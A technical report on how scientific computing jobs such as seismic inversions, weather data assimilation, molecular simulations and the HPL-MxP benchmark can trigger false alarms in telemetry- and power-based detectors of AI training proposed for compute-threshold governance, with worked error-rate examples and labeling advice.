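# Scientific computing as a source of false alarms in detecting AI training

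## What a training detector sees, and why scientific jobs can trigger it

A training detector is any procedure that uses measurements of computing hardware to judge whether the hardware is training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. These measurements, known as telemetry, include power draw, memory use, clock speed and network traffic. They describe what the hardware is doing but do not reveal the program or its data. Researchers have proposed such detectors mainly to help enforce rules on the largest AI models. Developers train these models in data centers full of graphics processing units (GPUs) and other accelerators, which are chips built for highly parallel arithmetic.

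Scientists use the same chips as AI developers for climate models, molecular simulations and other calculations. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), based on the June edition of its ranking of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, counted 276 systems with accelerators, up from 255 six months earlier. Of these, 107 used NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which AI companies also buy to train language models. Only 27 new machines entered the list in November, according to TOP500 (2026), so the June count is probably still close. Not every machine on the list does science, but the overlap in hardware is large enough that chip type alone cannot distinguish a research center from an AI developer. A detector has to examine what the chips are doing, and scientific computing and AI training have much in common there too.

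### Why governance proposals need a detector

The rules at issue apply to models whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the federal government (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The order took effect in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Other thresholds remain in law or under discussion, and which scientific models they cover is a separate legal question.

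Unless someone can check, a threshold binds only those who report honestly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and detailed design for such checks. Firmware on each accelerator would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in its memory. Developers would record every training run, and inspectors would compare the snapshots from a random sample of chips with those records. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could assemble a hidden stock. The design depends on security features that many chips already sold lack, which is one reason later work turned to signals that an outsider can measure.

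*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including network taps and power sensors. It covers uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. At that scale, a verifier has to establish that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that no large undeclared work is running alongside it. Telemetry mostly helps with the second task, by letting the verifier estimate how much computing took place and check whether the declared jobs account for it.

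Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, have the narrower goal of showing that a known group of chips is not carrying out a large training run. They would exclude data centers too small or too poorly equipped to support one, then classify enough of the remaining chip-hours as something else. They consider this classification difficult because training and other AI work both reduce to basic arithmetic on the chip. They also note that AI chips sometimes do non-AI work, and they expect many of the same methods to work for identifying it. That expectation needs testing, because most of the differences they list separate training from inference (running a trained model to get outputs without changing it), and running a climate model is neither.

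Domestic proposals face the same problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies classify their customers' workloads, but cautions that earlier results with classifiers may not carry over to frontier AI in production. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliable classification that preserves customers' privacy as an open question. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, treat classification as a prerequisite for catching developers who split a training run across accounts or providers. They also warn that a developer might disguise training as a weather forecast or a physics simulation. A regulator therefore cannot exempt every workload that looks like science.

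### Training steps and time steps

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them by repeating a training step many times. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides this step into three phases. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples and produces predictions. The backward pass computes gradients, which indicate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The optimizer update then uses the gradients to change the parameters. Inference involves only the forward pass.

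The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of data takes roughly three times as much as inference. For the transformer networks behind language models, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On that estimate, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If one accelerator sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 accelerators for 100 days.

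The simplest way to share such a run is data parallelism, in which each accelerator holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch. An all-reduce, a network operation that sums numbers from every processor and sends the result to all of them, then combines the gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Developers also split models that are too large for one chip, placing different layers, or parts of a layer, on different accelerators. In synchronous training, the standard method, all the chips in the cluster wait for one another before continuing. Shavit described training in 2023 as using hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power demand of data centers, puts the number of accelerators at tens or hundreds of thousands.

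A simulation advances a physical state through time in small steps. In a weather model, the state might be the temperature, pressure and wind in each cell of a grid. In molecular dynamics, it is the position and velocity of each atom. At each step, the program uses physical laws to calculate the next state from the current one. A molecular dynamics program computes the force on every atom and then moves the atoms accordingly. With a typical step of two femtoseconds, simulating one microsecond takes 500 million steps. On a large machine, each accelerator usually handles one region of the simulated space and exchanges values along its edges with the accelerators handling neighboring regions.

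The resemblance is easiest to see in simplified form:

- Training: new parameters = old parameters + an update computed from gradients
- Simulation: new state = old state + a change computed from physical laws

AI training and scientific simulation both keep a large array of numbers in memory, do a burst of arithmetic on it, exchange results over a fast network and repeat, sometimes for weeks. An ordinary simulation has no backward pass or optimizer, and much of its communication is between neighbors instead of across the whole machine. But telemetry doesn't directly show whether a burst of arithmetic is a backward pass. A detector has to infer this from the effects on power, memory and traffic, which vary with the code, the size of the problem and the hardware.

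Some scientific jobs also train neural networks, for uses such as weather prediction or protein modeling. A detector that flags one of these jobs has correctly detected training on the hardware, even if no rule was meant to cover the model.

### Counters on the chip

The cheapest signals come from counters built into the accelerator. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second on NVIDIA chips:

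- how busy the processor and the memory are, as two percentages;
- the amount of memory in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- traffic to and from the host computer, counted separately.

Reading these counters does not measurably slow the job. More detailed profiling tools can show which operations a chip performs, but Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent for one of them, far too much for continuous monitoring.

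Their classifier uses average power and utilization from the counters to check whether a job runs in the same operating range as training. It also uses features that follow the signal over time, such as how regularly it repeats, to help settle ambiguous cases. A simulation may match training on both, since well-optimized code keeps the accelerator busy and its time steps recur at a steady pace. Training needs extra energy for its backward pass, which helps separate it from inference on the same data, but a physics code can draw as much power as training does.

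The nine counters also omit measurements that would help detection: the numerical precision of the arithmetic, the activity of the specialized matrix units that perform most of the computation in training, and the traffic between accelerators. Other monitoring tools provide some of these.

Counter readings are also hard to trust because the operator's own software collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could report invented values or replay a recording of permitted work. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, likewise assumes that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and explores timing and memory measurements as an alternative. A rule written with dishonest operators in mind may therefore have to rely on fewer or coarser signals, and honest laboratories would face any false alarms those signals produce.

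### Network traffic

Cloud companies already record how much data moves between the machines in a cluster, according to Seferis and Fist. The volume and timing of this traffic can show that many accelerators are working on a single job. This helps rule out inference, because Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficient inference needs only dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips, while large-scale training links thousands. But a large scientific simulation is harder to rule out, since it can also occupy thousands of accelerators that communicate at every step. The pattern of which accelerators communicate with each other may be more informative than the total volume of traffic.

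Network taps could also record a sample of the data itself. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing such samples with what the declared job should produce. The comparison works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Capturing everything that passes between chips would require changes to the networking hardware around them, and taps placed farther away capture less of it.

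### Sensors outside the chip

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by using its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz. The optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training, apparently because memory speed limits it and the chip draws less power while it runs. The method requires physical access to the hardware, and the results come from a single accelerator.

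False alarms also depend on how the verifier uses a probe. The detector in that experiment checked for signals that looked like training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested a signature check, which compares the signal with recordings of the work the operator declared and flags anything different. A new simulation code could set off this check even if it looked nothing like training.

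Meters on a rack or a whole building are easier to install but give less detail. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the training step, which at this scale repeats about once a second. In the paper's model, computation fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power then falls by around 30 percent while the accelerators exchange gradients. Two readings a second can be enough to find this pattern. It is visible because the accelerators are synchronized. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, the cycle amounted to a few watts out of about 370.

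Accounts of the cycle's shape differ. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) also describes high power during computation and low power during communication, and *EasyRider* reports that large clusters may cut their power draw by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second. However, *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a study of grid monitoring data, describes a brief spike when the machines synchronize. A detector tuned to one shape could miss the other, so it is probably safer to look for the regular repetition.

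A periodic schedule is the sign of training that a scientific simulation can most easily produce. Kimpson and colleagues state that their meter detects such a schedule and cannot establish that the computation is training. They list loops in non-AI programs among the possible causes of false alarms. Their power traces came from a model of a data center, and they set their alarm threshold against simulated inference, so their false-alarm rate does not describe a center that runs scientific codes.

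### Four measures of error

Detectors can flag jobs that aren't training and miss jobs that are, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of each mistake a detector makes. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 jobs at one computing center.

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training jobs | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Other jobs | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| All jobs | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |

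The base rate is the share of all jobs that are training, here 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of training jobs that the detector flags, here 48 of 50, or 96 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of other jobs that it wrongly flags, here 38 of 950, or 4 percent. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that are training, here 48 of 86, or about 56 percent. Although its recall and false-positive rate seem good, the detector in this example is wrong in nearly half of its flags.

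Precision depends on the base rate as follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The same detector's precision rises to 96 percent at a center where half of all jobs are training, and falls to about 11 percent where only 5 jobs in 1,000 are. A precision figure from one collection of jobs therefore does not apply to another with a different share of training. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, for instance, 867 of 1,404 runs were training, a higher share than is likely at most centers devoted to simulation.

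An operator can lower the score at which a detector raises a flag, which catches more training but also flags more simulations. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for hidden training to accept more false positives than a cloud company that wants to avoid disturbing legitimate customers.

A false-positive rate also needs to specify whether it is per window, per job or per project. Kimpson and colleagues score power in five-minute windows, or 288 a day. If each window had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a day-long simulation would have a 94 percent chance of at least one. Real windows are not independent, because a code whose rhythm resembles training may trip the detector in nearly every window, while another never does. The three rates can therefore differ widely for the same detector, which is why Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from many windows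 before flagging a run.

Anyone who builds a detector or writes a rule around one needs to know how often the detector misreads scientific work as training, and how much legitimate research the rule would flag as a result. Researchers can measure the error rate on scientific codes, but the amount of research flagged also depends on how many projects run such codes, how many accelerators they use and for how long, and whether the rule applies to jobs of that size.

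## Deciding which flags are errors

Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on what the regulator wants to know. A rule could turn on any of three questions about a job:

1. Is it AI? The job trains or runs a neural network.
2. Is it training? The job changes the network's parameters.
3. Is it training that the rule covers? The run exceeds the compute threshold, and the model meets the rule's other conditions.

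Whether a flag is an error depends on what the detector is meant to find. Suppose a detector flags 100 jobs at a research center. Sixty train neural networks, 25 run trained networks inside simulations, and 15 are physics codes with no network. The detector's precision is 85 percent if the target is any use of neural networks and 60 percent if the target is training. If the target is training above the threshold, and only one of the 60 training jobs exceeds it, precision is 1 percent.

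Gargiulo and Kulp answer the first two questions in sequence, first classifying a workload as AI or non-AI and then separating training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari report their main result only for the second question, grouping inference and non-AI work together as "not training". Neither detector's output is enough to answer the third question, because a compute threshold applies to a whole run, and a window of a few seconds does not show how long the run lasts. A regulator would have to add up the flagged accelerators and hours, then check the model against the legal definitions.

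Even whether a program counts as AI can be unclear. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI recordings include softmax and layer normalization, two operations that transformers use constantly, each running alone in a loop. The non-AI label is reasonable because no network is running, but it means the answer depends on the whole program, not on the individual operations. It can also be unclear whether scientific programs are doing training, because some train networks that look like equation solvers and others compute gradients without training anything.

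### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network stands in for the solution of a differential equation. To model heat flow along a rod, for example, the network takes a position x and a time t and returns a temperature u. Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = average of (u − measured temperature)² + w × average of (∂u/∂t − k ∂²u/∂x²)²

The first part is the data misfit, which compares the network's output with measurements. The second part is the residual of the heat equation, where k describes how quickly heat spreads through the rod. The residual is zero wherever the output obeys the equation, so the program can evaluate it at points without measurements. The weight w balances the two parts. *Adjoint-Matching Neural Network Surrogates for Fast 4D-Var Data Assimilation* (2021) describes extra loss terms like this as one of the basic ways to improve networks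 on scientific data.

The program reduces the loss by gradient descent, using the ordinary training step plus extra differentiation to compute the derivatives in the residual. Researchers sometimes use such a network to solve one problem and then discard it, and they may think of it as a numerical method. But the job changes a neural network's parameters at every step, so a detector that flags it as training is correct.

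These networks are usually small. One with eight hidden layers of 100 units has about 70,000 parameters. At six operations per parameter per data point, 100,000 updates on 10,000 points each take about 4 × 10^14 operations. Even if computing the derivatives in the residual multiplies that by ten, the total is more than 20 billion times smaller than 10^26.

### Machine-learned force fields

Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces for molecular dynamics but are slow, so researchers fit a neural network to a sample of them and use the network in the simulation. DeePMD-kit is one software package for doing this. *86 PFLOPS Deep Potential Molecular Dynamics simulation of 100 million atoms* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that fitting the network typically takes less than a day on one GPU. Fitting the network is training, but even a modern accelerator sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations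 a second would perform only about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in a day, about one three-millionth of 10^26.

Running the simulation is a different job, and it is inference because the network's parameters stay fixed throughout. At each step, the program describes the surroundings of every atom as a set of numbers, and the network converts this description into an energy. Backpropagation then gives the forces, because the force on an atom is the negative gradient of the total energy with respect to the atom's position.

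A DeePMD simulation is inference, but unlike a language model answering a question, it makes a backward pass at every time step. Its processors also exchange forces with their neighbors and use an all-reduce for global quantities such as the total energy. A detector that treated backward passes or all-reduce operations as proof of training could therefore raise a false alarm. A detector that looked for the optimizer update would be more likely to classify the simulation correctly, since the simulation has none.

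The simulation can also be far larger than the training. Lu and colleagues simulated 113 million copper atoms on all of Summit, a US supercomputer, and reached 86 × 10^15 operations a second. At a center that uses such a force field, the job that stands out may be inference, while the training was a small job that finished earlier, perhaps elsewhere.

The name DeePMD doesn't show whether the program is fitting a neural network or using one. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPU programs by their power use and put DeePMD in the same broad class as the training of LLaMA2-7B, a language model. Anyone who adds DeePMD to a test needs to record which of the two it is doing. Some projects alternate between them. They simulate until the atoms reach unfamiliar arrangements, run new quantum calculations on those arrangements, and refit the network.

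### Adjoint methods

The hardest cases contain no neural network. Scientists often need to work backward from measurements to their causes, such as from earthquake recordings to the structure of the rock the waves crossed. They guess the structure, simulate the waves, compare the result with the recordings and adjust the guess. An adjoint method calculates how to adjust millions of unknowns at once, using about as much computation as running the simulation again.

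Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Seismic Inversion with Automatic Differentiation*, set out the mathematics. Let U_k be the simulated waves at time step k, and let θ be the unknown properties of the rock. A matrix A(θ) advances the waves by one step:

U_k = A(θ) U_(k−1) + source

The misfit J is half the sum of the squared differences between the simulated and observed waves at all n steps. After the forward run, the program works backward from the last step, carrying a quantity λ:

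λ_n = U_n − observed_n

λ_(k−1) = A(θ)ᵀ λ_k + (U_(k−1) − observed_(k−1))

The gradient is then a sum over all the time steps:

∂J/∂θ = Σ λ_kᵀ (∂A/∂θ) U_(k−1)

Zhu and colleagues prove that reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, produces exactly the same λ at every step. The time steps of the simulation correspond to a network's layers. Since the gradient depends on the waves from the forward run, the program must store or recompute them, as training does with the intermediate results of a forward pass.

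The software and the way it splits work across GPUs also resemble those used in AI training. Zhu and colleagues built their inversion program on TensorFlow, a library for training neural networks. Each GPU simulates different wave sources and computes a gradient. The program combines the gradients on the host processor, updates θ and sends the new values back to every GPU. This is data parallelism with wave sources in place of batches of text. GPUs ran the code more than 20 times as fast as conventional processors for one type of wave and more than 60 times as fast for another, so seismologists have good reason to use accelerators.

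An inversion of the rock beneath Europe and western Asia comes closer still. Schiller, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *The upper mantle of Europe and Western Asia*, used more than 260,000 pairings of an earthquake with a recording station. For each update, their program:

- picks a quasi-random mini-batch of earthquakes;
- simulates each one forward and then runs the adjoint;
- sums the gradients over the earthquakes and smooths the result;
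- updates the model with L-BFGS, a method that uses recent gradients to choose a better step.

Schiller and colleagues held back 17 earthquakes as a validation set to guard against overfitting. They acknowledge that the mini-batches came from machine learning.

The number of updates is the clearest difference from training a large language model. The European inversion made 310 updates, while a language model trained on 17 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million makes about 4 million. An inversion's updates are also much slower, because each one requires complete simulations in both directions. The European study simulated about an hour of ground motion for every earthquake in the batch. A five-second window would therefore usually contain only time steps of the wave simulation, with no update. A detector tuned to the optimizer update would probably not flag such a window, but one that looks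 for any steady rhythm might.

Size and numerical precision are less useful for distinguishing scientific computing from AI training. Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, estimated a billion unknowns describing how an earthquake moves the seafloor, in order to forecast the resulting tsunami. A small language model typically has about a billion parameters, though the largest have far more. They worked in double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, while AI developers usually train with 16 bits or fewer for most of the arithmetic. *Single-Precision in the Tangent-Linear and Adjoint Models of Incremental 4D-Var* found, in a simplified atmospheric model, that reducing precision made the adjoint a poorer match for the forward model, which is a reason to use higher precision in adjoint codes. Still, weather centers are moving parts of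 their systems to 32 bits, and a detector can use precision only if its telemetry includes it.

Some inverse problems can be solved without a long series of updates. The usual method for the tsunami problem would take about 250,000 iterations, each with a forward and an adjoint run, or roughly 50 years on 512 GPUs. Henneking and colleagues instead ran one adjoint simulation per seafloor sensor in advance, which lets them solve the equations directly in 0.2 seconds once data arrive. They scaled the adjoint code to all 43,520 GPUs of the El Capitan supercomputer. Because the job has no repeated updates, it resembles training less than its size and use of adjoints suggest.

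### Weather data assimilation

Weather centers use adjoints to find the best starting point for each forecast. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the method at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, known as 4D-Var. It looks for the correction δx to the initial state of the atmosphere that minimizes

J(δx) = ½ δxᵀB⁻¹δx + ½ Σ (H_i δx_i − d_i)ᵀR_i⁻¹(H_i δx_i − d_i)

The first term penalizes large departures from the previous forecast. The second compares the corrected forecast with observations in each 15-minute slot of a 12-hour window. δx_i is the correction carried forward to slot i, H_i converts it into the quantities that instruments measure, and d_i is the gap between the observations and the previous forecast. B and R_i describe the expected errors in the forecast and the observations.

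ECMWF solves this problem in four rounds. Each round runs the full weather model at high resolution, then repeatedly applies a simplified linear model and its adjoint at a lower resolution to improve the correction. When ECMWF introduced 4D-Var in 1997, it used two rounds, with 50 and 20 of these iterations. The job ends with an estimate of the weather at a particular time, and a new job begins for the next 12-hour window. A short recording could well show forward and backward passes, as in AI training, but the job as a whole does not resemble a months-long training run.

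*Learning 4DVAR inversion directly from observations* (2022) also notes that 4D-Var obtains its gradient by a mechanism equivalent to backpropagation. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) uses a machine-learning library to differentiate the forecast model automatically, whether that model consists of physical equations or is machine-learned. When it is machine-learned, gradients pass backward through the trained model to correct the weather conditions it takes as input. As with DeePMD, this is AI and it uses backpropagation, but it is not training, which took place earlier when the model was fitted.

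### Where to draw the line

Someone could reasonably object that seismic inversion is training. It fits a model to data with mini-batches and gradients, and it uses a validation set. Seismologists also want the finished model to predict recordings from earthquakes not used in the fit. A rule that defined training as fitting any model to data by gradient descent would include seismic inversion, perhaps unintentionally.

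A better test is whether the job changes the parameters of a neural network. This matches the purpose of the governance proposals, and an inspector with access to the code can check it. Awkwardly, though, if a seismologist used a neural network to represent the wave speeds in the rock and updated its parameters instead, the job would count as training, even though its purpose would be the same and its power draw might hardly change. Telemetry alone may not distinguish the two versions, so the rule has to determine whether a flag is an error, and inspectors may need other evidence to apply it.

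The table applies this test to the hard cases. The last column assumes a threshold of 10^26 operations and no special provisions for scientific models.

| Job | Is it AI? | Is it training? | Is it covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a physics-informed neural network | Yes | Yes | No, far too small |
| Fitting a force field | Yes | Yes | No, far too small |
| Molecular dynamics with a fitted force field | Yes | No, parameters stay fixed | No |
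| Simulation that refits its force field along the way | Yes | Yes, during refitting | Only if the refitting exceeds the threshold |
| Seismic inversion for rock properties | No | No | No |
| Seismic inversion with a neural network representing the rock | Yes | Yes | Only above the threshold |
| 4D-Var with a physics model | No | No | No |
| 4D-Var through a trained neural network | Yes | No, only the weather state changes | No |
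| Training a neural network to replace the weather model | Yes | Yes | Only above the threshold |
| Tsunami inversion with precomputed adjoints | No | No | No |

Published accuracy figures may be of little use for judging these cases. For instance, none of the 25 non-AI workloads in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings runs an adjoint. They are an idle chip and short loops of single operations such as sorting, matrix multiplication and Fourier transforms.

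### Fixing the verdicts before testing

Verdicts chosen after a test can change its result. Suppose that a test includes 200 jobs labeled as non-training, 20 of them seismic inversions, and the detector flags 15 of the inversions and 4 of the other jobs. The false-positive rate is 19 out of 200, or 9.5 percent. If the developer then decides that inversions are a form of training after all, the rate falls to 4 out of 180, or about 2 percent, although the detector is no better than before. Whoever runs the test should therefore take these steps before collecting any results:

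1. Write down the question in one sentence. For example: "Does this job change the parameters of a neural network?" If the rule has a compute threshold, state separately how the regulator will estimate the number of operations.

2. Choose the unit and define its label. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer update, and leaves windows with part of an update out of the detection rates. That definition suits a test of short recordings, but a training run whose steps last longer than five seconds would have no windows that qualify. For a job, a simpler label is whether it updates a network at any point. A project needs a further decision, since one day of fitting a force field may precede months of simulation. Labeling the whole project as training would be accurate under the job definition but would greatly overstate how much training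 took place.

3. Give a verdict and a reason for every hard case that the detector is likely to meet, using the table as a starting point. Base each label on the program's code and settings, not on its name or on the telemetry that the detector will read.

4. Date the list and keep it fixed during the test. If a new kind of job turns up, have someone who has not seen the detector's output decide its label. Where people still disagree about a case such as seismic inversion, publish its results separately, so that a regulator with a different definition can recalculate the error rate.

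## Dense linear algebra and low-precision arithmetic

Language-model training and Linpack, the benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking, both spend most of their arithmetic multiplying large matrices. In one layer of a network, the program multiplies a matrix X, with a row for each token, by a matrix of parameters W. A training step needs three multiplications for that layer, where G is the gradient with respect to the layer's output Y:

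- forward pass: Y = XW
- backward pass, for the layers before it: GWᵀ
- backward pass, for the layer's own parameters: XᵀG

Each one takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter per token, which is where the usual estimate of six operations comes from.

High Performance Linpack (HPL) solves N linear equations, Ax = b. It first factorizes A into a lower-triangular matrix L and an upper-triangular matrix U, after which finding x takes little computation. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supercomputer does this. At each step, the program factorizes a block of N_B columns, sends it to the other processors and swaps some rows. It then subtracts the product of two matrices from the part of A that remains. If n rows and columns remain, the subtraction takes about 2n²N_B operations. Adding these up as n shrinks from N to zero gives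 about (2/3)N³ operations.

Matrix multiplication suits accelerators because it reuses its data. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 2n² input numbers, so for large n, memory rarely slows the arithmetic units, and the chip runs near its power limit. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, ran Linpack on a server with four NVIDIA H100s and recorded 695 watts during each solve for a chip rated at 700 watts. Training also draws a lot of power, though perhaps less. The highest average in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) was 7.79 kilowatts, from training the language model Llama-13B on a server rated at 10.2 kilowatts. The comparison is rough because only the training figure covers the whole server. Still, a detector that treats high power as a sign of training would probably flag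 Linpack.

The "busy" percentage that NVIDIA chips report counts any time when a program is running, so it could be close to 100 for both dense linear algebra and AI training. More detailed counters may distinguish them. Jain and colleagues measured how much of an NVIDIA A100's peak arithmetic and memory speed different programs used. A loop of large matrix multiplications fell into their compute-intensive group, but training LLaMA2-7B fell into the memory-intensive group. Training includes many operations limited by memory speed, such as normalization and the optimizer update. However, Jain and colleagues ran the LLaMA2 job at reduced size, and large, well-tuned training runs probably use more of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

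### How HPL-MxP works

HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, is even closer to training because it does most of its arithmetic in the low-precision formats that AI developers use. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, set out the procedure:

1. Generate a random matrix A that the program can factorize without swapping rows.
2. Factorize A into L and U in low precision, and use them to get a rough solution x.
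3. Calculate the residual r = b − Ax in 64-bit arithmetic. It measures how far x is from satisfying the equations.
4. Use L and U to estimate a correction from r, and add it to x.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until x is as accurate as a 64-bit solver would make it. A run that needs more than 50 rounds is invalid.

Steps 3 to 5 are called iterative refinement. Suppose the equation is 3x = 1 and the low-precision arithmetic can only approximate 1/3 as 0.33. The first solution is 0.33, and the residual is 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01. Multiplying the residual by 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033, so the new solution is 0.3333. The next round gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the program always multiplies the residual by 0.33 rather than by a more accurate value of 1/3.

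For step 4, Dongarra and Luszczek recommend GMRES, a method that combines information from successive rounds and handles difficult matrices better. Without L and U, GMRES took more than 700 rounds on their larger matrices, so the low-precision factorization is essential.

The work of factorizing an n × n matrix grows with n³, while the work of each round of refinement grows with n², so a large machine spends nearly all its time on low-precision matrix multiplication, as Glenn Lockwood's page *HPL MxP* points out. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the score. Some entries began using 8-bit arithmetic around November 2025, and the rules now require at least 16 bits. Dongarra and Luszczek describe one scheme that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in 32 bits, which is also common in training.

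The score is about (2/3)n³ operations divided by the total time, whatever precision the machine used. The table shows how long the four fastest machines would need to reach three compute thresholds at their HPL-MxP speeds. El Capitan's speeds and the HPL-MxP speeds of Aurora and Frontier come from the November 2026 results in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report from Открытые системы. Goto and colleagues give the Linpack speeds of Aurora and Frontier. LineShine's Linpack speed comes from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), and its HPL-MxP speed, set in June, comes from ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list*.

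| Machine | Linpack (10^18 operations/s) | HPL-MxP (10^18 operations/s) | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| El Capitan | 1.81 | 16.7 | 1.7 hours | 7 days | 69 days |
| Aurora | 1.01 | 11.6 | 2.4 hours | 10 days | 100 days |
| Frontier | 1.35 | 11.4 | 2.4 hours | 10 days | 102 days |
| LineShine | 2.20 | 7.9 | 3.5 hours | 15 days | 146 days |

LineShine leads on Linpack but comes fourth on HPL-MxP. It has no accelerators, and so gains less from low precision.

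### Run length and compute thresholds

A machine that sustains 10^19 operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^22 operations in an hour. That is 36 percent of a threshold of 10^23 operations, 0.36 percent of one set at 10^25, and 0.036 percent of one set at 10^26.

Aurora's best run of the HPL-MxP benchmark solved a system of 57,693,696 equations, which works out at 1.28 × 10^23 operations in about three hours. A regulator who estimated operations from chip activity and mistook the run for training would conclude that it exceeded a 10^23 threshold. At the same speed, a run would have to last about 78 times as long to reach 10^25 operations, and about 780 times as long to reach 10^26. Confusion with this benchmark is therefore a practical problem for rules with low thresholds, but much less of one for rules aimed at the largest models.

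This holds only if the regulator counts each benchmark run separately. Staff may run Linpack many times while tuning a new supercomputer, and those runs could add up to a large total. Such periods are temporary; Aurora's operators, for example, made no full-system submissions after November 2024, when the machine moved to scientific work.

A detector that judges short windows in isolation also can't use run length. Aurora's three-hour run contains about 2,200 five-second windows on each of 57,000 accelerators, and the detector could flag most of them. A regulator can't safely ignore every short job either, because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it in a new job.

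### Features that separate the benchmark from training

Several differences between scientific computing and AI training could help a detector that monitors a whole job. Researchers have measured some of these differences, but mostly in only one of the two workloads.

| Feature | HPL-MxP | Training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each step | Shrinks throughout the run | Usually constant | Measured for the benchmark through its own timings, not through telemetry |
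| Optimizer update | None | Repeats throughout | Measured in training; its absence from the benchmark follows from the algorithm |
| Memory | One large matrix throughout | Parameters stay while intermediate results come and go | Inferred from how the programs work |
| End of the job | 64-bit refinement | No equivalent | Inferred from how the programs work |
| Duration | About three hours on Aurora | Weeks or months for the largest models | Calculated from the benchmark's published size and speed |

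The shrinking matrix is probably the most distinctive feature. Goto and colleagues timed each phase of an ordinary Linpack run on 9,234 of Aurora's nodes. Matrix multiplication took most of the time at first, but as the matrix shrank, swapping rows became the slowest phase and the machine's overall speed fell. HPL-MxP needs no row swaps, but its speed followed a similar course, with a short warm-up, a long plateau and a gradual decline.

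A five-minute recording of an HPL-MxP run could look like steady training, although an hour-long one would not. Aurora's run handled 1,536 columns at a time, so its first update took about 10^19 operations, or roughly 0.9 seconds at the run's average speed. This is close to the one-second training step that power-based detectors look for. The time per update then falls with the square of the remaining matrix's width. At a constant speed, it would drop by only about 2 percent in the first five minutes, but by 23 percent in the first hour.

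These intervals might not appear in the power signal. The Aurora program transfers data while the accelerators compute, so the chips may not pause between updates. To find out, anyone testing a detector should record the power of a complete HPL-MxP run, from warm-up to refinement.

In short recordings, the lack of an optimizer update may be an easier way to distinguish HPL-MxP from training. The update stands out because it is limited by memory, and HPL-MxP spends little of its plateau on memory-limited work. But other parts of a benchmark, such as waiting for the network, could also briefly lower power. Testing a detector on a simple loop of matrix multiplications, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp recorded, would not show whether it mistakes such pauses for an optimizer update.

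Memory use is a weaker clue. Aurora's matrix occupied about 6.7 petabytes, or 117 gigabytes per accelerator, and the program keeps it in place for the whole run. In training, memory use rises as the forward pass stores intermediate results and falls as the backward pass uses them. However, AI software often reserves a large block of memory once and reuses it, so the counter for memory in use could stay flat in both cases.

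### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

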